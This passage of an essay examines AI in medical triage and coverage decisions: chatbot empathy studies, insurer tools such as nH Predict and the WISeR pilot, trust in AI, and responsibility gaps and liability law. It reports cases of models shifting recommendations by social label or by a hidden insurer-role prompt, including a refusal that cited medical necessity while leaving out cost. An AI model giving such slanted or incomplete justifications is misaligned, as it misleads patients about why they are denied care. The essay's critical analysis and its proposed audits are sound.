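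The students heard only from Sheri. If they had also heard from the other children, they might have sympathized with the children more equally. Dr Goodwill can talk to both Webster and Suarez, but a doctor with 30 people in the waiting room can't get to know them all, and she will never meet the patients who arrive on Friday.

Inzlicht and colleagues add that people tire of empathising and empathise more readily with their own group. In their own informal tests, ChatGPT kept expressing empathy, did so equally for different groups, and cited fairness when asked to favour someone. But a model can express equal sympathy for two patients and still recommend different care for them. When Mahmud Omar and colleagues changed only the social label on an emergency case, nine models changed their recommendations. Inzlicht and colleagues also point out that people may feel most cared for when someone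 makes an effort for them. Patients offered endless sympathy by software might come to find their doctors cold.

In *The utilitarian case for AI-mediated clinical decision-making*, Armitage (2023), a general practitioner, argues that clinicians are sometimes obliged to hand decisions over to AI. He argues that people who would otherwise get no healthcare should have a "digital doctor" if its advice leads to better results than having no doctor. He considers it unethical to have a human read scans or photographs of skin when software does so more accurately. He also argues that software should rank patients when they compete for appointments.

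His example of competition is the 8 a.m. scramble at British surgeries, where appointments go largely to patients who are lucky in the phone queue. Luck is a poor reason to see one patient before another. A system could instead collect everyone's symptoms before eight, compare all the patients, and give the first appointments to those in greatest need. No receptionist could compare a hundred patients in a few minutes.

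Armitage's argument depends on the premise that results would improve. In 2023 he thought it inevitable that good enough systems existed or soon would. Later evidence is less encouraging, since people who used chatbots in Bean's experiment were no better than the control group at deciding where to seek care. Armitage also assumes that ranking patients by need does the most good for the greatest number, but a consistent utilitarian would rank them by benefit and would sometimes leave the sickest person waiting.

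The argument also does little to justify the outcome to patients who lose out. If Suarez is owed good treatment, the unit's good overall results don't excuse failing to give it to him. Still, someone who isn't a utilitarian can believe that each patient is owed good treatment and that a doctor's feelings are not part of it. Armitage himself doesn't want to do away with compassion. He expects doctors to spend more of their time explaining decisions to patients and comforting them, which he thinks no AI could entirely take over.

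### What the empathy experiments measured

If patients do better when they feel understood, a utilitarian has to count that benefit too, whether or not the understanding is real. Most of the experiments compare written replies to patients' questions. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from an online forum where doctors answer strangers for free, and had ChatGPT answer them as well, using the long-obsolete GPT-3.5. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, clinicians who didn't know who had written the replies gave 45.1 per cent of the chatbot's at least four points out of five for empathy, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors'.

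Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 comparisons of this kind, and in 13 of them at least one chatbot was rated higher than the humans. They pooled the 13 studies that had suitable data and found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in favour of the chatbots, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. The standardised mean difference is the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 73 per cent of the time.

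Individual results ranged from 0.99 in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of a chatbot that answered complaints. The only one of the 15 studies to use a validated empathy questionnaire found an advantage of just 0.15 for the chatbot, although it covered only four emails. In two studies, clinicians replied to their own patients and could see their records. One favoured the chatbot and the other the clinicians. None of the raters was the patient who had asked the question. Length probably helped the chatbots, since two studies suggested that shorter chatbot replies seemed less empathetic.

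Newer models still seem to come across as more empathetic than doctors on forums. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as more empathetic than replies from people tagged as physicians on Reddit, and rated Gemini higher than GPT-5.

The raters in most of these studies didn't know when they were reading a chatbot's words. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested how much that matters, using replies to 65 of the questions from 2023. Each of 1,454 American adults read one question and one reply, and imagined being the patient. The researchers told some participants the truth about who had written the reply and misled the others. The table shows the average empathy ratings out of five.

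| Who wrote the reply | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The rating fell by about 0.3 points if the rater believed a chatbot had written the reply, and rose by about 1.0 if a chatbot actually had. Trained coders found that the chatbot's replies contained more reassurance and more acknowledgement of feelings, while the physicians' replies seemed much more hurried.

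Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described their own emotional situations. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some to people. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, and less so if they suspected the person had used AI. The difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feelings and care. When participants wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over an AI.

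These results give some support to Montemayor and colleagues, because people evidently value believing that a person wrote the reply. But the chatbot in Ruben's experiment still scored higher than the physicians (3.30 to 2.58) when replies were correctly labeled. A patient who insists on a human reply may also get a rushed one. People's preference for human empathy might fade as they get used to chatbots, or grow as they tire of them.

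All these experiments measure how empathetic written replies seem to readers, and none of the participants had just lost a hospital bed to someone else. They don't show that a chatbot feels anything, or that patients who read its replies recover sooner or take their medicine more reliably.

Text written by a chatbot but presented under a physician's name received the highest rating in the table, which may tempt hospitals to do the same. If Dr Goodwill let software write to Suarez's family and signed the letter without reading it, the family might well find it moving, but they would have good reason to feel cheated if they found out. Howcroft and colleagues suggest that clinicians write the first draft and use AI to improve the tone. That way, the family would at least read what Dr Goodwill had decided to tell them.

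### Would it matter if the system had feelings?

Nobody has established whether present AI systems have feelings, but the hospital would owe Suarez the same duty of care either way. Even if researchers proved that a triage model felt real concern for him, courts would still judge his treatment against that of a competent clinician. His family would still have to sue the hospital or the manufacturer, because the model would still not be a legal person.

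The discovery would matter more to people who think patients lose something when nobody feels for them. A model that really regretted refusing Suarez would give his family part of what Tuvida finds in a doctor's regret, although they might have trouble believing the regret was real. It could also hurt other patients, because a model that felt sympathy for whoever was describing their symptoms might move that person up the list, as Batson's students did for Sheri.

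## Whom does the system serve, and is trust the right attitude to it?

Software with no feelings still serves somebody's goals, and a patient may have no way of knowing whose. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short but had no known illness. His height had always been at the 10th percentile, so about nine in ten boys his age were taller. His growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre in a stimulation test, below the American cut-off of 10 but above the 7 that many other countries use. Treatment would mean about two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, and might add about two centimetres to his height, or nothing.

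GPT-4 strongly recommended starting treatment as soon as possible when it played a specialist in children's hormones, but refused to approve the treatment when it played an insurer's representative. It cited clinical guidelines and the boy's bone age of 15 both times. As the doctor, it wrote that his advanced bone age left little time to act, while as the insurer it wrote that the same bone age suggested he was growing as expected.

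Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) presents this as a change in the model's moral and clinical judgement, but in the doctor's role GPT-4 was told to write a request for approval, so it could hardly argue against treatment. In the role of the insurer's representative, it only had to answer the doctor. The example shows that the model could write a persuasive medical case for either side. It is weaker evidence that the model would have decided differently in each role if the researchers had simply asked it whether to treat the boy.

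Refusing might well be right, because money spent on two centimetres of height can't pay for another patient's care. NICE would openly compare the two. But in the published extracts of its refusal, GPT-4 mentioned neither cost nor other patients, and wrote that the evidence did not show a clear medical necessity. A boy refused treatment to save money for other patients, or for an insurer's shareholders, would be told only that he didn't need it.

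### Instructions the patient doesn't see

A company that builds a medical assistant on a language model usually gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. The patient or doctor normally sees only the replies. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), an experiment on how models respond to patients' stated preferences, used a short system prompt to tell the model that it was assisting a physician and should work any stated preferences into its reasoning. An insurer could replace the instruction about preferences with one to choose the cheapest acceptable treatment, and the replies might look just as professional.

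The instruction need not mention money. "Recommend treatment only when guidelines clearly support it" sounds like ordinary caution, but it would rule out recommending treatment for the boy, because the guidelines differ on a level of 8.

Other people influence the model before a hospital or insurer writes its instructions. Developers train models partly on answers that people have written or ranked. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT, an earlier model. The system that answers a patient therefore reflects the contractors' preferences, the developer's policies and the buyer's instructions, which may conflict.

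GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models might not write the same letters. Chandak and colleagues and the rare-disease study tested much newer models, but neither gave them an insurer's instructions. In the rare-disease study, the models' choices differed depending on whether an individual or a committee was deciding, but the cases differed too.

Instructions meant to protect patients may not work either. In 2024 Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, decided whom to prioritise in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients. According to Harvard Magazine, he then showed three models samples of his decisions as guidance. GPT-4 became more consistent and agreed with him more often, while Claude became less consistent and agreed with him less. The same guidance can therefore have opposite effects on two models, though the result doesn't show which model made better decisions, because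 Kohane was the only judge.

### Doctors have divided loyalties too

Doctors have a reason to do too many procedures if an insurer pays them for each one, and too few if they get a bonus for staying within budget. Professional duties of loyalty are supposed to keep such interests in check, and the law supports those duties. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California held that a doctor must tell a patient about any research or financial interest that might affect the doctor's medical judgement. The patient, John Moore, had not known that his doctor was developing a commercial cell line from his tissue. For many services, American law also bars doctors from referring Medicare patients to companies in which the doctors have a financial interest, with some exceptions.

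Courts have been more tolerant of the organisations that create the incentives. Cynthia Herdrich's health plan rewarded its doctors for limiting care. One of them made her wait eight days for a scan at a facility the plan's doctors ran, and her appendix burst. Herdrich won $35,000 for malpractice, but in 2000 the United States Supreme Court held that she could not also sue the plan over the incentive under federal benefits law. The doctor was still held responsible for how she treated Herdrich, whereas a language model following a similar instruction has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages.

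Professional rules don't stop every abuse. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports a government warning that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes for wounds had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years, raising concerns about fraud. An insurer that questions a doctor's request may be protecting patients from unnecessary treatment as well as saving money.

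### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

American insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor or hospital asks the insurer to agree provisionally to pay before the patient gets the treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains this process in *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). Medicare covers people who are over 65 or disabled, and about half of them are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run.

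Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in one of these plans, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. In 2023, his estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it to refuse care. The company says that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that the tool helps staff and families plan, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

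The 90 per cent error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, where it is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, if 10,000 patients were refused care, 20 would appeal and 18 would win, and we can infer little from those appeals about the other 9,980 patients. High reversal rates are also not unique to this tool. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of insurers, federal investigators found that about 95 per cent of appealed refusals of skilled nursing care ended in approval, compared with 97 per cent of those naviHealth had processed.

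naviHealth's staff targets are better evidence of whose interests the tool served. The newsletter reports that in 2023 the company aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Under a target like that, a prediction of how long similar patients stay becomes a limit on how long this one may stay. An accurate program could still harm a patient who recovers slowly.

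In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that federal law barred most of the claims, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is therefore about whether the company kept that promise, and a court could decide that without considering how much rehabilitation Lokken should have had.

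The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth for this kind of care, and whether the tool's designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code and data. The magistrate judge left open whether the tool decides coverage.

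In May 2026 the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to sue on behalf of a class of patients, and said the case should be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip, because in September the magistrate judge extended one deadline and invited proposals to move others (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

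Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require prior authorisation for very few services. In January 2026 CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. It covers more than a dozen procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections into the spine for pain. Six private companies use AI to help review the requests. CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet* says the companies get a share of the spending they avert, which CMS calculates from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims* (The Independent, 2026), written by health economists, points out that the companies earn more when they refuse more requests.

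CMS has tried to limit this incentive. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, and CMS adjusts the companies' pay based on their speed and accuracy. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that a company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

The last safeguard works only when patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, only about 12 per cent of refusals lead to an appeal. If WISeR patients appealed at the same rate and won every appeal against a wrongful refusal, a company would still keep its payment for about 88 of every 100 wrongful refusals, unless a doctor successfully resubmitted the request or CMS found the error itself.

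The pilot has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, spinal injections fell by 15.0 per cent from their previous level, and the other services in the pilot by 19.5 per cent (summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether patients had lost wasteful or necessary care. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorisation, which reduces treatment even when people do all the reviewing.

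Some patients had trouble getting care. CBS News reported that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, drove to Oklahoma City for his usual back injection and only then learned that he now needed approval. He returned for the injection about a month later, and the two trips took ten hours of driving. In letters that Hanson describes, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days instead of the agreed three. CMS also questioned the pattern of refusals in Washington state. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed launch, and the letters don't show whether anyone lost care they needed.

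WISeR was still running in November 2026. The Senate had voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a proposal to repeal it, and the law funding it was due to expire on 11 December. CMS still planned to add services, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

### California's rule on who decides

California has tried to protect patients by regulating who makes the decision. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified health professional must decide each case, as Brown and Grimm (2025) explain in *Healthcare AI 2025*. A supporter quoted by the office of Senator Becker, who sponsored the bill, argued that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand" a patient's history and needs.

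The act also bars software from basing its determination solely on data about groups. Every risk score relies on data about past patients, but because of the word "solely", an insurer could presumably comply by considering a patient's own records alongside the prediction. The act might have restrained an insurer that used predicted days as a limit, but it probably doesn't bind Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state rules on them.

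A qualified decision-maker may work for the insurer and have the same targets as everyone else there. Another lawsuit alleges that a system at the insurer Cigna let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one claim a second. California's rule gives the patient a licensed decision-maker with professional duties, but it doesn't determine whose interests that person puts first.

### Reliance and trust

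Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting a program, even if everyone behind it is honest. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he wasn't walking for their sake. Baier thought trust means depending on someone's good will and so giving them the power to hurt us. Karen Jones added in 1996 that we expect the person we trust to be moved by our counting on them.

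Joshua Hatherley applied this distinction to medicine in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020). He argued that we can rely on an AI system but can't trust it, because it has no will and so can't be motivated by our dependence on it. He also worried that if doctors have to defer to software that is more accurate than they are, patients will rely on the software and may have less to trust their doctors with.

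Hatherley's distinction fits nH Predict well, because Lokken's dependence on its prediction could not have affected that prediction. But good will of this kind is also limited when patients compete. Webster and Suarez can't both trust Dr Goodwill to put them first, though each can trust her to tell them the truth.

In *Intentional machines* (2022), Georg Starke and colleagues defended trust in AI systems. They argued that a system carries the intentions of the people who made it, so it makes sense to judge those intentions as well as the system's reliability and competence. An accurate system may therefore still not deserve trust. nH Predict might forecast a patient's stay very well, but the patient would also want to know whether the company meant the forecast to help plan his care or to end it.

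If those intentions belong to the company, though, it seems simpler to say that patients trust or distrust the company. Mark Ryan took roughly this view in *In AI We Trust* (2020), and warned that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. A company has no feelings either, but the people who run it can change its targets, explain themselves and recognise that patients depend on them. A patient may still have to judge several organisations, because the developer, the hospital and the insurer can have different aims.

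Patients don't need to settle this dispute before deciding how much to check. Trusting someone usually means rarely checking up on them, which would be unwise with a system whose owner earns money from each refusal, whatever we call our attitude to it. Ryan's view is the most useful in practice, because it points patients towards people who can change the system.

### What patients accept

Most patients seem willing to have AI advise their doctors but want a doctor in charge. Felix Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries in 2023 and published the results in 2025. About 58 per cent had a positive view of AI in healthcare, but 73 per cent preferred that doctors lead decisions. People who can't get to a doctor at all might answer differently.

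Many Americans also doubt the institutions. In another 2023 survey, which Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt published in 2025, 66 per cent of about 2,000 adults had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and about 58 per cent had little trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. These people were judging the organisations behind the software, as Ryan thinks they should.

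There is less evidence on decisions about who gets treatment. In a series of experiments in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that participants disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine and elsewhere, even when the outcomes were good. People objected less when the machine only advised a human. But when Max Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked people in the United Kingdom about using AI to allocate donor livers, about 69 per cent found it acceptable. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, and valued accuracy and impartiality in a decision-maker more than empathy.

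That online survey was small, and its participants weren't waiting for a liver. Still, it suggests that people may want different things from their own doctor and from whoever allocates livers among strangers. A patient wants her doctor to be on her side, but whoever allocates the livers should be impartial. To compare the two, researchers would need to ask the same people about AI in both roles, and include some who had lost out in an allocation.

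### When reliance is reasonable

Patients can reasonably ask what a system's owner wants it to achieve, even though they can't inspect the system's motives. A hospital or insurer could publish its system prompt, the outcome the system predicts, any staff targets based on its output, and how the supplier gets paid. The rule that Moore's doctor broke already requires individual doctors to disclose their interests. UnitedHealth's patients had to sue, and they waited more than two years for a court to order the company to disclose what it had expected nH Predict to achieve.

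Published aims can be incomplete or false, so someone also has to test the system. An auditor could give it the same 10,000 requests twice, once with the insurer's instructions and once with neutral ones, and have independent clinicians judge every case where the answer changed. The clinicians should not know which instructions produced which answer. The test needs many requests because even a small shift matters. Kohane estimates that a 3 per cent fall in authorisations across the American system could redirect billions of dollars, yet few patients would notice it.

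The same approach works for the last intensive care bed. Suarez had no insurance when he fell ill. If an auditor changes only his insurance status, to insured, and the ranking tool moves him up, the tool is serving the hospital's finances, whatever its published aims are. If his place depends only on his chance of survival, he may still lose the bed, but he can rely on the hospital to have applied the rule it announced.

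Disclosure and testing do little unless someone can penalize the system's owner for what they reveal. CMS can withhold a WISeR contractor's pay or end its contract, and it threatened to withhold payments from the Ohio contractor, whose online portal was still not working by an extended deadline. But Medicare also saves money when contractors deny treatment, so CMS has a stronger incentive to penalize late paperwork than wrongful denials. Patients would have better grounds for relying on the system if the body that imposes the penalties did not benefit from the savings.

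## Who answers when an AI system harms a patient?

A regulator can fine a company that misuses an AI system, but patients can also be harmed when everyone has used the system honestly. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system confidently classifies it as benign. The system is more accurate than he is and has been right before when they disagreed, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment starts too late. Without the system, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement.

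The clinician had good reason to defer to the AI system, and the programmers had built something that makes fewer mistakes than radiologists do. The patient's family may still feel that somebody should answer for the death.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. When a machine does damage, people usually look for a fault by its maker or operator, because the maker and operator control what it does. Matthias thought this approach fails once machines learn from experience. Lang and colleagues reduce his argument to two premises: people often can't control or predict what a learning system will do, and a person is responsible for a system's actions only if they can sufficiently control and predict them. It follows that some of the harm such systems cause is nobody's responsibility. Matthias concluded that society must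 either accept this or do without learning machines.

The second premise is close to common sense, since we don't usually blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. The first premise fits some medical software better than other software. The British liver score changes only when NHSBT revises it. Developers train many hospital programs once on past records and then freeze them. Perhaps nobody can explain why such a program classified one tumour as benign, but a hospital can measure how often the program is wrong and decide whether to use it, even though it can't control each result.

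A European Commission report on self-driving vehicles distinguishes between having nobody to explain a harm, nobody to blame for it and nobody to pay for it. An insurer could compensate the family of the radiologist's patient even if nobody deserved blame, and a hospital could explain what happened without paying anything.

### Tracing, denying and volunteering

One reply to Matthias is that we can always trace the harm back to people. Ezio Di Nucci argues that someone who delegates a decision to a machine remains as responsible for the outcome as if they had decided themselves. In an example from Lang and colleagues, clinicians who use AI to run a weighted lottery for scarce resources are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board with the same odds.

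Tracing works well there because the clinicians set the odds. It also leads back to the radiologist, who chose to defer, but it doesn't show that he chose badly. Obermeyer and colleagues found a racial disparity that we can similarly trace to the developers' decision to predict costs. Whether the developers deserve blame depends on whether they should have checked how that decision affected Black patients. A developer who skipped the same check today would have much less excuse, because the finding has been well known for years.

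Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that there is a responsibility gap. He argued that if we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then no one should be held responsible and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Others reach a similar conclusion by appealing to professional standards. Suppose the profession accepts a cancer program that is right 97.5 per cent of the time. About 25 of every 1,000 patients will get a wrong result, but on this view the doctors who relied on the program will have done nothing wrong.

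Tigard is right that a death isn't always someone's fault. Patients sometimes die of drug reactions that nobody could have predicted, and few people call that a puzzle about responsibility. But even when nobody is to blame, a family may reasonably want an explanation, money to live on, and some assurance that the next patient will be safer.

Lang and colleagues accept that the responsibility gap exists and want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies to fill it by each voluntarily taking some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. A dog owner whose well-trained dog bites a visitor might similarly apologise and pay the doctor's bill, even though she was not careless. The three philosophers think that if people take responsibility in this way, it is acceptable for hospitals to use AI whose workings nobody can explain.

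Getting everyone to volunteer is difficult. A company facing a large claim has a strong reason to leave the apology to someone else, and the radiologist, whom the family has met, may end up making it alone. A hospital could avoid this by writing each party's share into the purchase contract. The arrangement would probably be more dependable because it would no longer be voluntary.

### Danaher's case for leaving a gap open

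These replies mostly assume that a responsibility gap would be bad. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome one, and he treats medical triage as perhaps the paradigm case. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations in which neither outweighs the other, so giving up either one leaves a moral stain. His example is a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old one, but not both.

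Some philosophers deny that such a choice is tragic. They say nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Others say a calculation, perhaps in QALYs, can show which duty takes priority. Danaher answers with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If I believe I got married on a Friday and discover it was a Saturday, I give up the old belief entirely. But if I want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, I may still want to go to New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicts of desire, so the doctor's sense of obligation to the patient who died will linger.

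Following Lisa Tessman, Danaher gives two reasons why tragic choices are so common. Values such as freedom and well-being don't seem to fit on a single scale, and one person can't replace another. He argues that even if both reasons are wrong, choices that seem tragic to most people will still weigh on those who make them.

People cope with that weight in three ways. One is illusion, or persuading themselves that there was no real conflict. This spares them distress and keeps them working, but the belief is false and may collapse. The German physicians who insisted that taking a patient off a ventilator for someone else involved no comparison may have been doing this.

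Another way to handle a hard choice is to delegate it to a colleague, a court or the toss of a coin. A colleague or court may be more expert or more impartial, but the people who decide then carry the strain. Danaher compares them to content moderators, who look at disturbing posts so that other social media users don't have to. People who delegate all their hard choices may also get worse at making them.

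The last option is to make the choice and bear the burden, which he calls responsibilisation. It is honest and develops character, but it can also leave a person with lasting guilt and expose her to punishment by people who would have chosen differently.

Delegating a tragic choice to a machine causes less suffering than delegating it to a person because, as far as anyone knows, machines don't suffer. A triage officer who takes over Dr Goodwill's decision may lie awake afterwards. But the advantage of using a machine disappears if Dr Goodwill still feels bound to answer for whatever it decides. Danaher therefore concludes that people should sometimes accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome of a delegated tragic choice. He limits this to choices that really are tragic and to reliable systems that take account of the competing values. He also wants people to keep making enough hard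 choices themselves to stay in practice.

#### Do his replies succeed?

One objection is that a lottery would do the same job. Danaher agrees that lotteries are often appropriate, but points out that many decisions, such as dividing money among hospitals, involve too many unequal considerations to leave to chance. This answer works well for budgets but less well for Webster and Suarez. Their prospects are about equal, so a coin toss would relieve Dr Goodwill of that decision as well as any program could.

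Di Nucci's argument about delegation is a more serious problem, and Danaher gives three answers to it. First, deciding to delegate is separate from deciding the outcome. Two farmers may be right to take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator even if the arbitrator divides it badly. Second, people who understand how hard a tragic choice is should be slow to blame someone for delegating it. Third, he doubts that anyone should be held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, even when no machine is involved.

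The comparison with the farmers is poor because an arbitrator can explain her decision and answer for it. The last answer is more persuasive, but it makes the machine less necessary. If it is unfair to blame Dr Goodwill for choosing Webster, her hospital could stop blaming her without buying any software. The program would then spare her only her regret. Tuvida sees that regret as a form of fidelity to the patient and would not want her to lose it.

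Companies might also use tragic choices as an excuse. An insurer could call every refusal of care a tragic choice between patients and blame an algorithm. Danaher would require an open discussion of whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it. He also suggests social insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm without holding an individual liable. Such funds can work, but they may exclude patients harmed by choices between patients. New Zealand has compensated people for injuries without proof of fault since 1974, but its law excludes injuries caused solely by a decision about allocating resources.

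The last objection is that algorithms make tragic choices harder to ignore. This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, a program some American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers showed that no such program can generally satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. A designer has to spell out a compromise between them that a judge could leave vague. Danaher concedes part of this, but replies that designers can build systems that don't reveal how they balance competing values, and that this may sometimes be an advantage.

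This is his least convincing reply. Somebody still has to choose the system's goals. A system that hides its trade-offs will also hide ordinary mistakes that involve no tragic choice, such as using the wrong patient's blood test. The hospital would in effect have returned to illusion, which he considers the least morally attractive of the three strategies. His argument is a good reason not to punish a doctor or a triage officer for a hard choice made carefully, but a much weaker reason to let nobody answer for a ranking that was wrong.

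### Suing over a wrong ranking

Suppose Dr Goodwill's hospital has bought a ranking program. It uses an old scan of Suarez's heart instead of the latest one, overestimates the risk of surgery and ranks him below Webster. Dr Goodwill follows the ranking, and Suarez dies before another bed becomes free. His family could sue Dr Goodwill, the hospital or the company that made the program.

#### The clinician

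To win a malpractice claim against Dr Goodwill, the family would have to prove that she fell below the standard of a competent doctor and that her failure caused the death. If the program had a good record and other hospitals used it the same way, a court might well find that following it was reasonable. The family would have a better case if the new scan was on her screen and she didn't look at it.

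Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that American malpractice law gives doctors a reason to follow usual practice even when an AI system recommends something better. Jurors may be less rigid than this suggests. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had received advice from an AI system. Doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care gave them no similar protection. Dr Goodwill can't learn much from either paper about who should get the last bed, because she has no standard answer to follow.

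#### The hospital

A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. In England and many American states, it also has its own duty to run a reasonably safe system. Suarez's family could argue that the hospital should have tested what the program does when a patient has two scans, trained staff to check, or acted on earlier errors. This may be their best claim, since the hospital chose the program and connected it to the records. They would need test results, error logs and complaints to prove it. If the hospital had tested the program properly and the fault was rare, they would probably lose.

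They might also lose because of the shortage. In April 2020 New York gave hospitals and staff immunity from many ordinary negligence claims over care during the pandemic, and it repealed that immunity a year later. A family who could prove carelessness in those months might still have received no compensation.

Even a family who can prove carelessness may be unable to prove that it changed the outcome. In Gregg v Scott, a 2005 English case, a doctor wrongly reassured a man with a lump under his arm, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. The delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42 to 25 per cent. The man lost his case by three judges to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. If Suarez had a 45 per cent chance of surviving with the bed, his family could lose for the same reason, even though the error took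 away that chance. Massachusetts and some other American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself.

When a program ranks patients, the family also has to show that Suarez would have got the bed if ranked correctly. If the bed would have gone to Webster or a third patient anyway, the program's mistake did not deprive Suarez of it.

#### The maker

Under product liability law, the family may not have to prove that anyone was careless, because the usual question is whether the product was defective. But American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Makers of medical products can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal law bars many state claims over medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices have reached the market through a lighter review, and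 federal law generally bars fewer claims over those devices.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one once the claimant shows it is likely. The company then has to rebut the presumption. This would help Suarez's family, who could hardly reconstruct the program's calculation themselves.

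The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A program sold in 2025 would generally stay under the old rules unless somebody had substantially modified it since. A family would also have to check their own country's law, because if the government has missed the deadline, they normally can't use the directive itself to sue a company. National rules can differ on some points, including whether a company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

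National law still mostly governs claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't itself give an injured patient a right to damages.

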